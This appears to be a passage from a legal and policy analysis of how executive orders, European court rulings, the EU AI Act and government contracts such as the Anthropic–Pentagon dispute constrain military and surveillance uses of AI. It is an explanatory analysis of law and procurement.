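The gap matters because AI now does a lot of this work. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers presumably shared the work, but witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control when AI leaves little time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

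A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive does not require this, though it may be the department's practice.

### Which rules are in force

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a June 12 letter how the department would protect troops and allies if a rapid rewrite cut testing or reduced commanders' judgement. Almost three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing review as current.

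| Rule | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Civilian uses of AI | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | AI policy across the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| M-24-10 (2024) | Civilian uses that affect rights or safety | Replaced April 2025 |
| M-25-21 (2025) | High-impact civilian uses | In force |
| NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | National security systems | Rescinded June 2026 |
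| NSPM-11 (2026) | National security agencies | In force |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Defense Department weapons | 2023 text apparently still in use, with an update overdue |

### Why courts seldom enforce these rules

NSPM-11 ends with a clause stating that it does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law". Presidents have put similar clauses in their orders since at least 1981, and judges generally respect them. This makes some sense, because a President who could be sued over every instruction to his staff would give fewer and vaguer instructions.

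A plaintiff might instead sue under the APA, but *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) put the President's own actions outside that law. The case arose from the 1990 census, in which the Commerce Department counted more than 900,000 federal employees posted overseas, most of them military, as residents of their home states. This cost Massachusetts a seat in the House, and the state sued. Five justices held that the APA allowed no review because the President took the final step of sending the figures to Congress. Justice O'Connor wrote that judges should not review a President's use of discretion under the APA unless Congress expressly said so. Plaintiffs could still bring constitutional claims. They can also sue an agency that carries out an order, but if a President personally waives his own rule on AI, they cannot challenge the waiver under the APA.

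Often the complaint will be that an agency failed to do something, such as monitor its AI. *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) makes such suits very hard. Environmentalists sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might one day protect as wilderness. The bureau had promised in its own plan to monitor the vehicles. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that judges can compel only a "discrete agency action that it is required to take", and that this promise was not a binding commitment. An agency that publishes a plan to monitor its AI and then does not follow it could use the same defence.

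An older case, *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), helps plaintiffs. Joseph Accardi, an Italian facing deportation, asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay. Regulations required the Board to use its own judgement, but Accardi said the Attorney General had already circulated a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, with Accardi's name on it. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that Accardi was entitled to a chance to prove this. The Attorney General could repeal the regulations, but he had to obey them while they were in force.

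The Accardi principle is narrow, though. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), a tax agent had secretly recorded conversations with Alfredo Caceres, who was accused of bribing him, without the Justice Department approval that the tax service's rules required. The Court let prosecutors use the recordings because neither the Constitution nor a statute required the approval. The justices also worried that excluding evidence whenever an agency broke its own rules would discourage agencies from adopting any. Courts have sometimes enforced internal manuals that protect individuals, but a plaintiff could not count on a court to enforce an OMB memorandum or a Pentagon directive.

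### The two test rules as executive orders

Suppose a President issued both rules in the strongest form an executive order allows, requiring an officer to approve every lethal AI strike and forbidding agencies from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

A foreigner wounded by an unapproved strike would have the injury needed to sue, but would probably lose. The order would almost certainly include the usual clause denying a right to sue. The APA exempts military authority exercised in the field in wartime. Judge Brown has refused to enforce a President's published rules on drone strikes. If a court did hear the case, it might presume that the military's log was accurate, and the President could withdraw the order before any judgment.

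The surveillance rule would do slightly better. If an immigration agency arrested a man and the papers in his case showed that its AI had found him by searching everyone's location records, he would have standing and could challenge the agency's decision to adopt the system. Judges ordinarily decide questions like whether the agency searched everyone's records. *Accardi* might not help him, but *State Farm* could, because in 2009 the Supreme Court added that an agency may not silently depart from its own policy. If he won on that ground, the judge would probably send the decision back for a better explanation. The agency could then supply one or ask the President for an exception. A Fourth Amendment claim would help him more, and it would not depend on the President's order.

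### A promise made to China

Presidents also make promises about AI to other governments. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts.

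No American court would enforce an oral understanding between two presidents. Even a ratified treaty often needs an act of Congress before judges will apply it. The wording Bessent reported is also as loose as the Pentagon's February 2026 statement, since an officer can be involved without approving any particular strike. Any force the promise has comes from each side's fear that the other will stop keeping it.

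### The case for leaving the rules to the executive

The best argument for executive policy is that AI changes too fast for Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any AI policy may be outdated in six months. Wood and Hamilton note that a small change to a model's training data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to follow, so testing must continue during development. Officials who test weapons can revise a technical standard several times while a bill waits for a committee hearing. NSPM-11 now requires an annual review of Directive 3000.09.

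Such policies also affect what officials do even when no court enforces them. Military lawyers have reviewed new weapons under the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974. A former official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had wrongly believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. This suggests that a policy can restrain people more than its text requires, at least until somebody corrects them. Commanders can also turn a policy into orders, and a soldier who disobeys a lawful order can face a court-martial.

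But the people who enforce the policy also decide when to change it. An analyst told Small Wars Journal that the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress. Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months, M-24-10 about a year, and NSM-25 a little over 19 months. Directive 3000.09 has lasted since 2012 under three Presidents, probably in part because it forbids little.

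Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the next one because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. He still thought Congress should codify the human role in decisions to use force. By then a Senate committee had endorsed a bill containing the directive's phrase about human judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

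## 2020 to 2026: European rulings on government algorithms and defence decisions

Americans who think an agency's AI policy is too loose often have no other law to rely on, but people in most of Europe can use the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries. Under Article 8, a government may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", meaning under rules that are public and clear enough to prevent arbitrary use, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as preventing crime or protecting national security. In 2020, courts in The Hague and London applied that test to government algorithms and ruled against the governments in both cases.

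### A secret score for welfare fraud

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour rules. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), public bodies could pool 17 categories of records, including people's work, tax, housing and past fines. The software gave points for each warning sign and flagged anyone whose score passed a threshold. Inspectors removed false hits, and the minister then sent the public bodies a "risk report" on each person who seemed worth investigating. A report could stay on file for two years without that person knowing. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

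Several civil society groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. The court declined to hear two writers who had sued as individuals, but it heard the groups because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of a general interest. Most of the groups would probably have lacked standing in an American federal court.

The judges accepted that they should show restraint when reviewing legislation, and that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion. The state said SyRI was only a simple decision tree, but it would not disclose the risk model because people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court said it therefore could not check the state's description. It also noted that the law allowed more advanced methods, that the system might be linking people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background, and that nobody independent checked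 in advance whether a project needed all the data it used. The court concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance, and held that its SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the groups and the people they represented.

The state had a reasonable argument for secrecy, since tax offices also hide how they choose whom to audit. The court said that other legal safeguards might make up for a secret model. But the secrecy hurt the government's case, whereas under *Reynolds* it usually hurts the plaintiffs'. A court might have been more lenient if the system had been used to find spies.

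The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. The court had refused to order the government to publish the model or destroy the data. In 2024 the Dutch parliament completed a law on data-sharing partnerships that opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### Faces in Cardiff and London

In 2017 South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition at public events. Software compared the faces of people passing the cameras with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and almost instantly deleted any that did not match. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the police used the system about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras twice in Cardiff. The police did not dispute that they had captured his face, so he did not have to prove it.

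The judges unanimously ruled for him, mainly because the rules were too vague. The police could add "persons where intelligence is required" to a watchlist, which in effect meant anyone who interested them, and no rule specified where they could put the cameras. This left so much to individual officers that the scanning was not "in accordance with the law". The same flaw invalidated the impact assessment that data protection law required, because the police had written it assuming they were complying with Article 8.

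The police had also broken equality law. The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, and the police had never checked whether the software was biased. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate the duty. The police also argued that an officer reviewed every match before anyone was stopped, but the judges replied that people misidentify faces too. A government could face the same problem under a similar statute if its AI vendor withholds such information.

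Bridges lost on proportionality, the part of the test that weighs the intrusion against its purpose. British judges ask four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have worked without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual and the community?

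Only the last was in dispute. The judges thought the effect on Bridges was negligible and did not become greater because it also affected everyone else in the street. They said balancing was "not a question of simple multiplication". That reasoning is a serious obstacle to challenging mass surveillance, whose harm lies largely in its scale. But Bridges had complained about two particular deployments, and the judges accepted that a court might need to count everyone affected when someone challenges a general policy.

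He won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. They did not appeal, and they later resumed scanning under new rules.

London's Metropolitan Police rewrote its live facial recognition policy in September 2024, after two people sued. One was Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the software had misidentified as his brother. Officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. In *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), two High Court judges upheld the new policy. It allows scanning only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also says who can go on a watchlist and requires officers to weigh the effect on rights each time. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and *The legality of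 police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) considers the significant questions that this narrow challenge left unanswered.

Big Brother Watch, the campaign group whose director was the other claimant, is supporting Thompson's attempt to appeal. It says the London police scanned 4.2 million faces in a year and that the government plans a five-fold expansion alongside a new legal framework. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the police will put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In a six-month trial of such cameras in Croydon, 470,000 people passed them and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The *Bridges* ruling led to clearer rules, which gave the police firmer legal ground for scanning far more people.

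### Parts for fighter jets

Britain and the Netherlands supply parts for the F-35 fighter, which Israel used in Gaza. Each country had a rule against licensing arms exports where there was a clear risk that the recipient might use them in serious violations of the laws of war. Campaigners in both countries went to court to enforce these rules.

In September 2024 the British government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law, so there was a clear risk that British arms exports might be used in serious violations of it. It suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, except for F-35 parts that it could not identify as going to Israel. Those parts go into a shared international supply, and ministers said they could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole programme, on which NATO's defences depend.

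Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, relying heavily on the Geneva Conventions, the Genocide Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty. British judges do not normally apply a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law, because ministers could otherwise make law by signing treaties. Al-Haq replied that the government had promised in its own export criteria to respect those treaties. The High Court rejected the claim in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025). It said that courts have very little room to overrule ministers on national defence, even where a domestic rule refers to a treaty. The export criteria also allowed exceptions announced to Parliament, and the minister had announced this one. The judges asked only whether his reasons were rational, and left an "acutely sensitive and political issue" to ministers who answer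 to voters.

The judges examined secret evidence in a closed hearing. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates took part, acting in the interests of the side that could not see the material. This is a better way to handle a classified AI log than accepting the government's word for what it contains, although the advocates generally cannot discuss the evidence with the people whose interests they represent.

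In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*. It reasoned that the minister had not claimed to be applying the export criteria when he made the exception, so Al-Haq could not argue that he had misapplied them.

Oxfam Novib and two other groups sued the Dutch government to stop it exporting F-35 parts to Israel. They lost at first, but in February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague found a clear risk that the parts would be used in serious violations of international humanitarian law, and ordered the government to stop the exports within seven days. The government appealed, and on October 3, 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court should not have assessed the risk itself, because that was the minister's job. But it gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence under the clear-risk test and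 kept the ban in place in the meantime.

British ministers could go on exporting even though they had admitted the risk, while Dutch ministers, who had not admitted it, had to stop. This is probably mainly because the Dutch test came from export criteria that bind EU countries, whereas the British criteria were guidance with a built-in exception. Whether courts would enforce a rule requiring human approval of AI strikes could likewise depend on its wording and legal status.

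Neither case gave a remedy to anyone harmed by a weapon. Relatives of the men killed in the Khashamir drone strike, having lost in Washington, also sued in Germany because the United States relays drone data through its air base at Ramstein. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025. It accepted that Germany might have a duty to protect foreigners abroad, but only against a serious danger of systematic violations of international law, and it found no such danger. The European Convention on Human Rights also offers little help against air strikes. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights held that people NATO had bombed in Belgrade were outside the jurisdiction of the countries that bombed them.

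### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its drafters excluded these systems mainly because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and because they thought international law was better suited to regulating lethal force. The Act therefore has no rule on whether a human must approve a strike. If an army lends a system to the police, however, the Act applies to their use of it.

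The police face much stricter limits. Since February 2025 the Act has banned them from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except to find certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow these uses, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each one beforehand. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the request is refused they must stop and delete the results. London's scanning of crime hotspots would probably break these rules if Britain were still in the EU.

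So a police force and an intelligence agency could run the same software on the same crowd, and only the police would have to comply with the Act. A government might be tempted to label ordinary policing as national security, and courts would then have to decide whether that was accurate.

The EU's Court of Justice had dealt with a similar argument in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). France and other governments wanted phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, and argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the purpose was national security. The Court held that a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. If a state makes companies collect or hand over data, EU law applies. If its agencies intercept communications themselves, without imposing duties on companies, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights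 apply.

The Court allowed blanket data storage only when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time and with review by a court or an independent body. It set a similar condition for software that analyses everyone's data, and required a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone. These conditions come close to a rule on mass surveillance with AI, but the national security exception is wide. In April 2021, France's highest administrative court found that the country faced such a threat and let the storage continue, subject to regular review.

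A government could not use the same argument to bring its intelligence agencies under the AI Act, because the exclusion applies whatever type of organisation does the work. The EU's general data protection law does not cover national security either, although it still binds a company that sells location records to an intelligence agency.

The European Convention on Human Rights covers intelligence agencies. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated Article 8, partly because a minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised it. The Court did not forbid bulk interception itself. The Court also lets people challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that anyone has spied on them, if their own country gives them no effective way to complain. The plaintiffs in *Clapper*, whose fears the US Supreme Court called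 too speculative, might well have got a hearing there.

### Do judges end up making policy?

A needlessly intrusive American programme can pass the *State Farm* test if the agency explained its choice properly. A European judge can also ask whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the benefit justifies the burden on the people affected. American courts ask similar questions only for certain claims, such as those about racial classifications or some restrictions on speech.

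Critics usually object that the last of the four questions is not a legal one. Voters disagree about how many arrests would justify scanning a million faces, and judges have no special skill in deciding that. In a case about interstate commerce, Justice Scalia compared this kind of balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Jonathan Sumption, a former British Supreme Court judge, has argued that the European Court has used Article 8 to take political questions away from elected governments.

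The criticism that judges impose their own policies is strong in principle, but it does not really fit the two algorithm cases. Bridges lost his argument that the police's use of facial recognition was disproportionate, and won because the police lacked adequate rules for it. The Dutch judges weighed interests, but mainly objected that nobody could check how SyRI worked. Both governments remained free to try again with better rules.

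British judges defer heavily to ministers in security cases. The government banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation in July 2025, and the High Court quashed the ban. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in June 2026 (Metzer, 2026, *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action proscription*). The appeal judges called the court the "ultimate arbiter" but held that the Home Secretary was better placed to strike the balance and should have a wide margin. A court would probably give an intelligence agency the same latitude over AI surveillance, and in that case proportionality review may be hardly stricter than American judicial review.

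## 2024 to February 2026: limits on use written into government contracts

A company that sells AI to a government can use the contract to limit what officials do with it, as Anthropic did, without waiting for a legislature or a judge.

### From a security clearance to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support Top Secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic did not win its first direct Pentagon contract until 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026).

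Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had not treated either ban as a security risk.

The autumn 2025 demand that Anthropic accept any lawful use arose in talks about GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. From December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

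Hegseth's January 9 memorandum extended the demand to every vendor and gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put the term into AI contracts (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to give in. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

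The department then sent new contract language, which Anthropic said made "virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Trump's order the next day gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. That same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel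 office blocked Claude. The formal designations followed in March.

### Who should decide

Trump and Hegseth argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a software company, decide how the military fights. The argument has practical force, because an officer in the middle of an operation cannot stop to ask whether a vendor would consider it surveillance. Michael told the court that on December 4 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Vendors' terms also differ, so a headquarters using four models might have to follow four sets of company rules on top of military law. And if vendors may forbid uses they dislike, such as surveillance, one could also forbid helping an ally it dislikes.

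Anthropic answered that it had based the bans on knowledge of its own product. In a January email, Amodei told the department that the proposals reflected how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess its operational expertise. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that in domestic surveillance it might gather more about Americans than the user intended. In his public statement, Amodei wrote that he had offered to work with the department on making such weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

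The reliability argument supports the weapons ban well. A manufacturer can set safe limits on its product's use without taking control of the customer's operations, as when it rates a crane for ten tonnes. The surveillance ban rests more on a view of what the law ought to be, and the Pentagon's objection to it is harder to dismiss because Congress exists to settle such questions. Still, a company may decline to sell its services for a legal purpose that it thinks wrong. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor and repeatedly offered to help it switch, so both sides agreed that it could stop buying Claude.

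Anthropic's terms were also narrower than the rule that an officer must approve every lethal AI strike. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely". Anthropic's terms might therefore have allowed a weapon that a soldier supervises without approving each shot.

### What "any lawful use" leaves to the law

A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its own limits. The contract then forbids only what a statute or the Constitution already forbids, and the vendor has no ground to complain about any other use. No American statute requires an officer to approve each strike, and agencies may buy records of Americans' movements, so the term adds nothing to the law on either test rule.

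An agency's own rules arguably help determine what is lawful, but Hegseth's memorandum also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Government lawyers are also the first to decide what the law allows. They treated the bulk collection of phone records as lawful for years before the Second Circuit disagreed in 2015.

The term can reasonably be defended on the grounds that elected legislators make the law, it is public, and it applies to every vendor alike. Soldiers already work under that system and do not ask a rifle's maker for permission to use it. But the law is a safeguard only to the extent that it is strict and enforceable, and people harmed by secret programmes have seldom been able to enforce it.

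### What other companies signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes," subject to limits weaker than the red lines.

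The Pentagon may not use the system to independently direct weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause currently forbids very little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve a strike. The original surveillance text banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and tied that ban to existing law.

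The Decoder reported that users had rallied behind Anthropic and pushed Claude to the top of the App Store. On March 2 OpenAI announced an amendment that strengthened the surveillance text. It bans deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had complained about. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the amendment covers only intentional surveillance, so an agency that searched everyone's location records to find foreign spies might say that it never meant to watch Americans.

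| Contract term | A strike that no officer approved | Bulk searches of purchased records about Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two restrictions | Banned if humans are out of the loop entirely | Banned |
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed unless the law forbids it | Allowed unless the law forbids it |
| OpenAI, February 27 | Allowed unless law or department policy requires human control | Probably allowed if some legal constraint applies |
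| OpenAI, March 2 | Unchanged | Banned if deliberate |

Less is public about the other two large suppliers. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement by late February, and Google was close to one, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to use xAI's model Grok on classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises from its published principles in February 2025.

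### What a broken promise costs the government

If the Pentagon had accepted a ban on mass surveillance and then ignored it, the vendor probably could not have asked a judge to order it to stop. Vendors can seek such an order against a private company, but usually not against the United States.

The Tucker Act of 1887 lets people sue the government over contracts, though it sends all but small claims to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. That court can award money but, outside a few areas such as bidding disputes, cannot order an agency to do or stop doing anything. A vendor might instead sue in district court under the APA. But the APA does not allow relief that another statute permitting suits against the government implicitly forbids, and judges have long read the Tucker Act as forbidding orders to perform a contract.

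Two emergency rulings in 2025 pushed more disputes towards the Court of Federal Claims. In *Department of Education v. California*, eight states had persuaded a district judge to restore cancelled grants for training teachers. The Supreme Court lifted the order, 5–4, because the APA probably does not let a district judge enforce a contractual obligation to pay money. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, researchers had lost grants on subjects the administration disfavoured. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided both parts of the ruling, thought the district judge could probably review the agency's guidance on which research to fund, but that claims over the cancelled grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. A plaintiff may therefore need two lawsuits, and winning the one about policy does not restore the money.

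A vendor can sometimes avoid this by relying on a right outside the contract. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), the D.C. Circuit let a company sue in district court to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data, because the company claimed rights under trade secrets law. No comparable law protects a usage policy. Copyright comes closest, since using software beyond its licence may infringe copyright, but Congress has limited the remedy against the government to money there too.

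Damages can be small when a government breaks a contractual limit on use. A German firm, Bitmanagement, licensed 3D software to the U.S. Navy, which copied it onto hundreds of thousands of computers without using the agreed tool to limit how many people ran it at once. An appeals court held in 2021 that the Navy had infringed the copyright. The firm sought tens of millions of dollars, but the trial judge awarded $154,400 because only a few hundred people had ever opened the program.

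A vendor would have an even weaker claim to damages if an agency had used the vendor's model for surveillance, because the agency would have paid its bills and the surveillance would have harmed the people being watched, not the vendor.

### Ending the contract

The government can escape a contract's terms without breaking it, because nearly every federal procurement contract lets it terminate "for convenience", meaning whenever doing so serves its interests. The contractor gets paid for the work it has done and for reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit it expected from the rest. In 1963 a court read this right into a contract that had omitted it. A contractor can object that officials acted in bad faith, but courts presume good faith and require strong evidence to find otherwise. Anthropic's July 2025 award was an "other transaction", a flexible kind of agreement that Congress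 exempted from most purchasing rules. The parties could therefore negotiate how to end it, though such agreements normally let the government leave too.

There are good reasons for this power. An army should not have to keep buying shells after a war ends to protect a manufacturer's profits, and a military that comes to distrust a piece of software should be able to drop it at once. But the power also means that a usage limit lasts only as long as the customer would rather accept it than give up the product.

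Under federal purchasing rules, agencies must buy commercial software on the vendor's ordinary licence, but only to the extent that the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. In 2018 GSA adopted standard terms that require a vendor to keep supplying its product while it pursues a claim that an agency broke the licence. The terms also bar court orders against the government unless a statute expressly allows them.

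### Can a contract freeze the law?

OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so its models must still meet current standards even if the government later loosens them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examined that claim within days. The contract language OpenAI published only partly supports it. The language cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to whatever law, regulation or department policy requires, with no date. Even if the contract did lock in the 2023 directive, that directive does not require anyone to approve a strike.

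Even a clearly worded freeze would not stop the government from changing its rules. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man had bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it promptly. Another part of the government then banned freight shipments of silk, and the price fell while he waited. The Supreme Court refused him damages because, under the sovereign acts doctrine, the government is not liable as a contractor for the side effects of actions it takes for the public generally.

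*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) limits it. In the 1980s regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and some of the banks collapsed. Congress remained free to change the law, but the Supreme Court held, 7–2, that the government had to pay for breaking its promise. The justices did not agree on a single explanation, but in the leading opinion Justice David Souter read the contracts as putting the risk of a change in the law on the government.

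A usage term modelled on the *Winstar* contracts could commit the Pentagon to the 2023 standards for the life of the deal, even if the directive changed. If the Pentagon then loosened the directive for all weapons, its lawyers would cite *Horowitz*, and the vendor would answer that the contract covered such a change. If the vendor won, its remedy would be damages, and it would again have trouble proving a loss.

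### People who did not sign

The people with the most to lose from a breach are those under surveillance or under fire, and they are not parties to the contract. Contract law sometimes lets an outsider sue if the parties meant the contract to benefit that person directly, but courts apply this exception narrowly to government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the government that capped the prices they charged clinics for the poor. A county that ran such clinics said the companies had overcharged it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the county could not sue, although the caps were meant to help clinics like its own.

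If an agency searched an American's location records, she would have a weaker claim to enforce the contract than the county did. A usage policy does not name her, and if the contract is classified she cannot read it. A villager in a war zone would have an even weaker claim. The parties could partly solve this by stating that anyone under surveillance may enforce the ban, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon signing that, and officials probably could not consent to such suits on the government's behalf without an act of Congress.

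The vendor may also be unable to enforce the limits itself. Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude ran through other companies, and a subcontractor ordinarily has no contract with the government. It has to ask the main contractor to bring the claim, and the main contractor may not want to risk losing a good customer.

### A standard clause for civilian agencies

GSA came close to imposing the Pentagon's approach on everyone who buys through it. The draft clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on March 6, gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, though vendors would not have to retrain their models. It also overrode conflicting commercial terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases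 Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the Anthropic dispute as background to the draft.

Companies objected, and GSA conceded the main points. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the June version dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. It limited the government's use to the purposes of each contract and to features the vendor sells commercially.

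The final clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", a policy that binds contracting officers at once while formal rulemaking follows. It overrides a vendor's terms of service wherever the two conflict (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). A usage limit on a subject the clause does not cover could presumably survive. The government may now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed this only until the vendor fixed a performance problem (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Vendors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.

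The data rules may matter more to usage limits than the licence did. Under the March draft, the government owned the prompts, answers and logs. The vendor's staff could look at them only when strictly necessary and had to delete them when the contract ended. Jenner & Block lists secure deletion and limits on human access among the requirements that the June version kept. These rules are sensible protections for government secrets and citizens' personal data, but they also mean that a vendor could rarely gather proof that an agency had broken a usage limit.

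### The two test rules as contract terms

Suppose the Pentagon signs a contract that requires an officer to approve every lethal strike that uses a vendor's model and bans using the model for mass surveillance of Americans. A year later, a newspaper reports that the Pentagon has broken both terms.

A vendor that contracts directly with the government can sue if the government breaks a promise to it, even if the vendor itself was never watched or shot at. The people affected almost certainly cannot sue under the contract.

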